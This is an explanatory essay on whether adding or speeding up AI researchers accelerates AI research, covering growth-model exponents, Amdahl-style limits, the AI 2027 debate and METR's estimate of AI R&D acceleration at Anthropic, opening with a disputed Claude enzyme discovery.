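In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists gave only high-level direction, according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. The agents collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme's gene. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

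Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's enzyme finding was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been studying these enzymes for four years. Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than the company suggested.

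The case for an independent discovery rests mainly on Anthropic's records. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. Anthropic also told The New York Times in September that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin observed that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, which fits Mestre's suspicion about expert guidance.

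Experts at Anthropic could have pointed the agents toward these enzymes without knowing about the Copenhagen work, so expert guidance alone wouldn't make the finding a copy. Outsiders can't judge how closely the two findings match until they can read that work. If they do match and Anthropic's account is right, this is an ordinary multiple discovery. The 950 agents could have shared every result with one another and still have repeated the Copenhagen team's work, because they had no access to it.

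## How growth models count parallel researchers

To estimate how much faster a field would advance with more researchers, economists usually combine all the losses from working in parallel into one number, the duplication exponent λ. They rarely model individual discoveries or the teams that repeat them. Forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself depend heavily on λ, and most assume it stays the same however many researchers there are.

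### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it in essentially this form:

Rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology (for example, how many calculations a computer can do per dollar), R is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

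The exponent β represents the fishing-out effect, in which researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, a field that needed ten years for one doubling would need twenty for the next and forty for the one after. Steady exponential growth therefore requires more and more researchers, and Jones suggested that a growing population had supplied them.

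### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

The equation also gives a speedup that we can compare with Amdahl's. A field with N times as many researchers gets from one level of technology to another N^λ times as fast. The exponent β affects how long this takes, but it changes the time by the same factor for a large group and a small one, so it cancels out of the speedup.

The table treats today's whole field as the "one worker" in Amdahl's law.

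| Researchers, compared with today | Speedup if λ = 0.5 | Speedup if λ = 0.8 | Amdahl's law (1% of the one-worker run is serial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 times as many | 100 | 1,600 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 1,000 | 63,000 | 99.99 |

Of the three, Amdahl's law gives the largest speedup for a hundredfold expansion and by far the smallest for a millionfold expansion. With a constant λ, each extra researcher is less useful than the last, but enough researchers can produce any speedup. Under Amdahl's law with a 1% serial share, the speedup can never exceed 100, however many researchers are added.

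A constant exponent may be a good approximation for modest changes in a field's size but a bad one for enormous changes. In Price's model of random duplication, for example, a tenfold increase from one seeker per twenty ideas to one per two fits an exponent of about 0.9, but a tenfold increase from one seeker per idea to ten fits an exponent of only 0.2.

### Why λ is hard to measure

Suppose that for decades the number of researchers in a field has grown by 4% a year and its technology by 2%. The growth rate of technology stays steady only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ must be half of β. The pairs λ = 1, β = 2 and λ = 0.5, β = 1 fit this history equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first be 100 times as fast with the first pair and 10 times as fast with the second.

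Growth data therefore reveal λ only in combination with other exponents, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known evidence, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research. This could be because ideas became harder to find, because researchers got in one another's way, or both. The study also measured research by spending, which includes equipment as well as people.

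In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated both exponents for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages their results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With λ at 1.40, doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. Researchers may help one another that much, but there are other explanations. Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers in each area, which leaves out people in neighboring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. The uncertainty is also large, with a 90% range for λ/β of 0.4 to 2.7 in one of the three areas.

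An experiment could separate the two exponents by starting groups of different sizes on the same problem from the same point. The ideas would then be equally hard for every group, so any difference in progress would come from group size. Trammell gives this as a reason for testing growing populations of AI agents on one problem.

### Forecasts of self-improving AI

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could speed up its own development includes a parallelization penalty, an exponent like λ. The model raises each period's research input to this exponent, which is below 1, before adding it to the running total. With an exponent of 0.7, for example, a hundredfold increase in research input would count as only a 25-fold increase.

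Davidson expects the penalty for parallel work to be smaller for AI labor. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and less able people join, so extra money buys less research. In historical data, this looks like a loss from parallel work, but it wouldn't happen with identical copies of a model.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, asks what would happen once AI does all AI research. If the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β.

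This condition is convenient because it depends only on the ratio λ/β, which we can estimate from historical data. It holds if software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and conclude that this has probably outpaced growth in research effort.

Chan and colleagues use the same condition to estimate the speed of a possible intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. With their average exponents, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

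The ratio of the two exponents determines whether progress would accelerate, but how quickly it would accelerate also depends on their individual values. Halving both to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 leaves the ratio unchanged, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, and a tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17.

The number of researchers could also jump as soon as AI can do the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model would use about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. Even a thousandfold increase would make progress about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 16,000 times as fast if it is 1.4. The 17-month estimate doesn't include this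 jump because it starts from today's pace.

These calculations assume that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the efficiency of AI researchers from their capability, defined as the share of research tasks they can do at all.

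The tasks that only humans can do then set a ceiling on research output. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10%, so output can rise at most tenfold, which is Amdahl's limit for a 10% serial share. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, which raises the ceiling to about 370-fold. The ceiling rises further as AI learns to do more tasks. Progress in this model keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

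### More researchers or faster ones

If R stands for the total amount of thinking, the same exponent λ applies to adding researchers and to speeding up the existing ones. Suppose coding takes up half the time of every research project and AI starts doing it almost instantly. The same people now finish their projects twice as fast, with no new duplication because nobody has joined the field. But a model that counts this as twice as many researchers, with λ = 0.5, predicts progress only 1.41 times as fast.

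A better equation would keep the number of researchers, N, separate from their speed, v:

Rate of progress = δ × v × N^λ × A^(1 − β)

If everything in a field happens twice as fast, including its experiments, the field advances twice as fast. In the scenario described earlier, 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person replace each researcher. If λ is 0.5, counting these copies as 900 researchers gives a speedup of 30, while the equation above gives 164. A low λ therefore reduces the benefit of extra copies but not of extra speed.

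Whether efficiency gains go toward more copies or faster ones can determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. If a company uses every gain in efficiency to run more copies, progress slows, because λ is less than β. If it can use the gains to run the same number of copies faster, progress speeds up, because the relevant exponent is then 1 instead of 0.5. In practice, a more efficient model doesn't always think proportionally faster, and its experiments may take as long as before.

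### Trammell's ceiling on useful research

With a constant λ, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Some models therefore reach infinite progress at a definite date, called a singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Economists generally expect such a model to stop matching reality before that date.

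Trammell argues that the assumption fails much earlier. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

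Trammell's model therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which is the means of dividing research, coordinating it and recombining the results. Useful research is limited by whichever input is scarcer. If P is the largest number of researchers that current parallelization technology can support, the model can be written simply as

Useful research input = the smaller of R and P

This has the same form as the limit from dependency graphs, where the speedup can't exceed either the number of workers or the work divided by the span. In Trammell's model, though, the limit rises as technology improves.

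Trammell thinks P has usually been larger than R, meaning that fields have mostly been short of researchers rather than ways to use them. If so, historical estimates of λ come from a period when the ceiling hardly mattered, so they can't show where it is.

After AI takes over research, R could grow very quickly, and the outcome would depend on how quickly P grows. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates with the exponents used by Chan and colleagues. With those exponents, useful research must grow by about 65% for each doubling of software quality just to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

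| Growth of P each time software quality doubles | Trammell's case | Change in the growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more, keeping up with the number of AI researchers | The conventional result holds | 31% faster |
| 80% | An explosion still happens, but more slowly | 13% faster |
| 65% | Growth stays exponential | No change |

In the last case, automation may still cause a large one-time increase in the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating. If P grew even more slowly, progress would eventually slow down.

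The new input can only make an explosion harder to achieve. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, both Trammell's model and the conventional one rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on how fast P can grow, which nobody has measured.

### What sets the ceiling and what could raise it

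Part of the limit comes from experiments, because training a model includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

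Toby Ord, in a Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, concludes that a singularity requires the time for one round of self-improvement to approach zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove for their own version of the growth equation that any fixed delay before new software joins the research prevents a singularity. Progress can still be extremely fast. With the exponents above and a three-month delay, about the length of some current training runs, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about 39% every three months.

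Coordination is the other part of the limit. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results, move to the most promising problems and combine what they find. In the coding experiments described earlier, a typical team was faster than a single agent when a program assigned the work, but slower when the agents divided it themselves. Trammell cites Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example of parallelization technology, since a better team lets one project use more computing power at once.

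Trammell expects AI copies to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same knowledge and context as the others, without years of education. AI researchers presumably also won't leave a company to found a competitor. Replacing people with AI could therefore raise P a lot at once. But P would still be finite, and raising it further would be a research problem with its own limits. If AI agents could share their internal states directly instead of writing messages, coordination might become much easier, but their training runs would take just as long.

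### Responses and possible tests

Chan and colleagues cite Trammell and accept part of the objection. They note that researchers have checked these growth models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence. They still use constant exponents in their 17-month estimate, so they implicitly assume that P keeps up.

Cunningham, Trammell, Whitfill and colleagues let the exponents change as people, computing power or data become scarce. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold but has been rising.

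None of this shows how large P is or how fast it could grow. Trammell proposes a test using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Researchers would look for the number of agents at which extra ones mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then measure how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

Trammell also suggests studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT's training. If each one helps about equally with or without the others, separate teams could have found them all at the same time. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order, and more researchers might not have found them much sooner.

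## Whether AI labor finishes research sooner or does more of it

Trammell's proposed NanoGPT test would show how many agents can usefully work toward one goal. A company with millions of AI researchers could also give them many goals at once. That would make better use of them but wouldn't bring any one result sooner.

### One model or many questions

Amdahl's law applies when a company wants its next model as soon as possible. Suppose a new model takes twelve months. Design, programming and small experiments take eight, the main training run takes three, and people then spend a month testing the model and deciding whether to release it. If AI does the first eight months of work ten times as fast, the model arrives after 4.8 months, a speedup of 2.5. If AI does that work instantly, the company still waits four months, a speedup of 3. Three months is realistic for the training run, since Chan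 and colleagues report that runs can currently take that long or longer.

The company can raise this ceiling by changing the job. Chan and colleagues suggest making training more efficient, or repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though they say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Halving the training time in the example would raise the ceiling from 3 to 4.8. The company could also design the next model while the current one trains. It would then release models more often, but each would still take just as long to make.

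Gustafson's law applies when a company uses the extra labor to take on more questions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made reported progress on about 9% of them.

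Copies of a model can work on separate problems with almost no coordination, so doubling the number of problems would take about twice as much computing power but hardly any more time. The run doesn't show whether 4,000 copies working together on one problem would have solved it sooner than one copy. A mathematician waiting for a particular theorem would have benefited only if it was among the 9% of problems solved.

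People can also check the results in parallel by reading different papers. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which translates mathematics into Lean. That leaves roughly 400 for people to check. But if a second round of problems builds on the first round's answers, it has to wait for them.

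### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. They estimated how long each stage would take people without AI help or extra computing power. The median estimates add up to well over a century. They also estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster research would advance with AI at that level.

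The last column below uses Amdahl's law to give the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed if AI did everything else instantly.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Largest share left at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence in all fields | 2,000 | 0.05% |

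The software engineer Steve Newman argued that such small shares were implausible. Developing a model involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs, evaluating safety and much else. Newman imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, and progress can be at most 100 times as fast. That would rule out the two highest multipliers, but not the multiplier of 25.

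One commenter suggested that the law could instead favor AI. If 199 tasks take people a year each and one takes 100 years, an AI that is half as fast on the short tasks but 100 times as fast on the long one could finish everything in two years by running the tasks in parallel. Newman replied that no single task dominates AI research in this way.

Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wasn't involved in the forecast, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including whatever would otherwise delay it, so an AI that was useless at ten important activities wouldn't have reached the milestone.

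Newman expected that for some time AI would be so bad at certain tasks that running it faster or in greater numbers wouldn't help. For example, a huge number of fast agents may contribute very little if they choose bad experiments. If so, the multipliers could be right for the AI that the forecast describes, but that AI could take much longer to arrive.

Another disagreement was about choosing experiments. *AI 2027* gives the example of an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no faster than people at carrying them out. It argues that good enough choices could more than double the rate of progress, even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time. Suppose a team would normally need 100 experiments in a row to find an improvement, and better judgment cuts that to 20. Each experiment takes as long as before, but the improvement arrives five times sooner. This is consistent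 with Amdahl's law because the team is no longer doing the same job and has shortened the chain of steps, as the learned models of molecules did.

Newman objected that research involves many different activities, so better choices can't make up for every slow activity. Lifland thought judgment multiplies the value of the whole effort. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees at an AI company use computing power about ten times as well as the median employee, and that AI could eventually exceed the best by a factor of 100. The factor of 100 is a long extrapolation from a guess, and nobody knows how much better than the best people an experimenter can be.

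In a follow-up, Newman accepted the broader definitions and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. Newman also said the milestones might take longer to reach under these definitions, and still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, while admitting that this was an intuition without strong evidence. It remained unclear how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups are possible when computing power, outside data and human expertise grow slowly. Newman had found no complete public list of the activities that go into making a model, so nobody could say what share of the work each one took.

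### More copies or faster ones

Greenblatt also argued that AI can speed up a step even if extra workers can't share it. In the forecast, as in Forethought's scenario, superhuman AI researchers outnumber human researchers 30 to 1 and think 30 times as fast. They could therefore do the ten difficult activities 30 times as fast, even if they were no better at them than people.

If 1% of the one-worker run is serial and all the work is thinking, this mix gives a speedup of about 700, compared with about 90 for 900 copies at human speed. Greenblatt put the ceiling at 3,000 (100 times 30), but reaching it would require doing the other 99% of the work in no time.

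Liang, whose model treats novel decisions as the serial part of a job, is skeptical of parallel work but agrees on this point. In Liang's example, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thinking in under four days. Progress would look fast to people, even though the AI would go through as many steps as a person would.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. Greenblatt granted that computing power could be a very important bottleneck, and compared AI research with pure mathematics because mathematics needs almost no experiments. If each of the 1,000 best mathematicians had a billion copies running at 1,000 times human speed, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. The same copies would speed up AI research less if they spent most of their time waiting for experimental results.

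Chan and colleagues give another reason to expect large speedups. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that more or faster researchers would speed progress up dramatically. If thinking takes half of a project's time and training runs take the other half, thinking ten times slower makes the project take 5.5 times as long, while thinking ten times faster makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

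### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If every experiment takes an hour of coding and an hour of planning, instant coding can only double the number of experiments. But when coding takes little time, researchers can change the proportions. They might test ten versions of an idea when they would once have picked one by careful thought.

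Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If coding takes up a share a of researchers' time and becomes g times as fast, and they then divide their time in the best way, their output rises by a factor of

S = (a × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ = 0, no substitution is possible and the formula is Amdahl's law, where 1 − a is the share of time that doesn't speed up. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes S = g^a. The table assumes coding starts as half of the work.

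| Elasticity of substitution | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.5 | 50.5 | No ceiling |

Even limited substitution between coding and planning doubles the ceiling on the research speedup, and an elasticity of 1 or more removes it. Very large speedups remain difficult, because with an elasticity of 1, coding would have to become four million times as fast to make research 2,000 times as fast. Extra code can replace some planning but not all of it, so the elasticity may also fall as the mix becomes more extreme, much as λ may fall when a field becomes enormous.

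Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, used this formula to interpret a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding were half of the work and research required coding and other work in fixed proportions, they could have used at most twice as much code. So if the new code is as valuable as the old, coding and other research work must be able to replace each other to some extent.

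Kwa calculates that coding agents alone would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive, and that this estimate hardly changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. Assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. A rough correction for this, taken from a 2025 experiment, lowers the range to about 1.8 to 2.1. The researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

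Research speeds up less than its researchers do because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that the speed of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast with the same computing power.

### What happened to programmers' output

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

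If both figures described the same programmers, and coding activity measured their speed, Amdahl's formula would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release. The other 64% would limit the speedup to about 1.6 times. But releases may now contain more code, or programmers may be writing code that nobody needs. Some companies release software on a fixed schedule. We would expect the gap between the two figures if testing, review and decisions about what to build delay releases, but the gap doesn't show that those steps have to happen in sequence. Some might go faster with more people.

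*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) did double per developer. The firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them, so there is no sign that the extra changes were more faulty. Any bottleneck in handling these changes therefore still allowed twice the throughput. However, developers told to double their output may split their work into smaller pull requests, and the count doesn't show whether any particular feature was ready sooner.

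AI agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a programmer supervises four agents for two hours and each finishes one task. Each task took two hours, but the programmer averaged one every half hour. In a February update on its experiments with programmers, METR (2026) called its measurements of time per task unreliable for people who run several agents at once. Its May survey separated speed from value because people may use AI for extra tasks that METR (2026) says wouldn't otherwise have been worth prioritizing.

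### Human attention as the serial step

Liang's model suggests one reason why faster programmers may not finish projects much sooner. When AI makes each person more productive, their colleagues have more output to combine and check. In one example, the best team size without AI is 100 people, who finish the project in 100 units of time. With AI that makes each person ten times as productive, the best team size is 18, and the project takes 55 units, a speedup of 1.8. If all 100 people stayed on the project and used AI, it would take 155 units, longer than without AI.

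These results depend on the coordination overhead Liang chose, so they illustrate a possible limit but don't measure one. Liang also assumes that people have to integrate everyone's output themselves. If AI agents can do some of that work reliably, or automated tests can replace human checks, the overhead falls.

Human involvement in AI research is already shrinking quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development AI did on its own, with only general human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other 74%, so the actual speedup could be larger. A serial fraction based on what people had to do in March would have been out of date by August.

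### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

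The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. METR also found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

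This comes close to measuring a fixed-size speedup, unlike a count of manuscripts or pull requests. If scores rise twice as fast, the company needs half as long to get from one level to the next. The comparison period already included some AI help, so the speedup over research without AI could be larger. But the index covers tasks with clear answers, and METR considers its connection to broader abilities uncertain, so Newman's question about messy work remains open.

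The doubling exceeded the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had predicted for the year, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that a doubling by this date puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

METR's figures put only a loose limit on the serial part of AI research. If AI has doubled the speed and the tasks come in fixed proportions, the steps that AI hasn't sped up can have taken at most half of the original time. They might have taken 40%, which would limit the total speedup to 2.5, or 4%, which would limit it to 25. A single measurement of the speedup isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but a series might be, because gains would shrink as the steps AI hadn't sped up took up more of the remaining time.

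Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that training runs, human review and other slow steps won't hold up progress before then.
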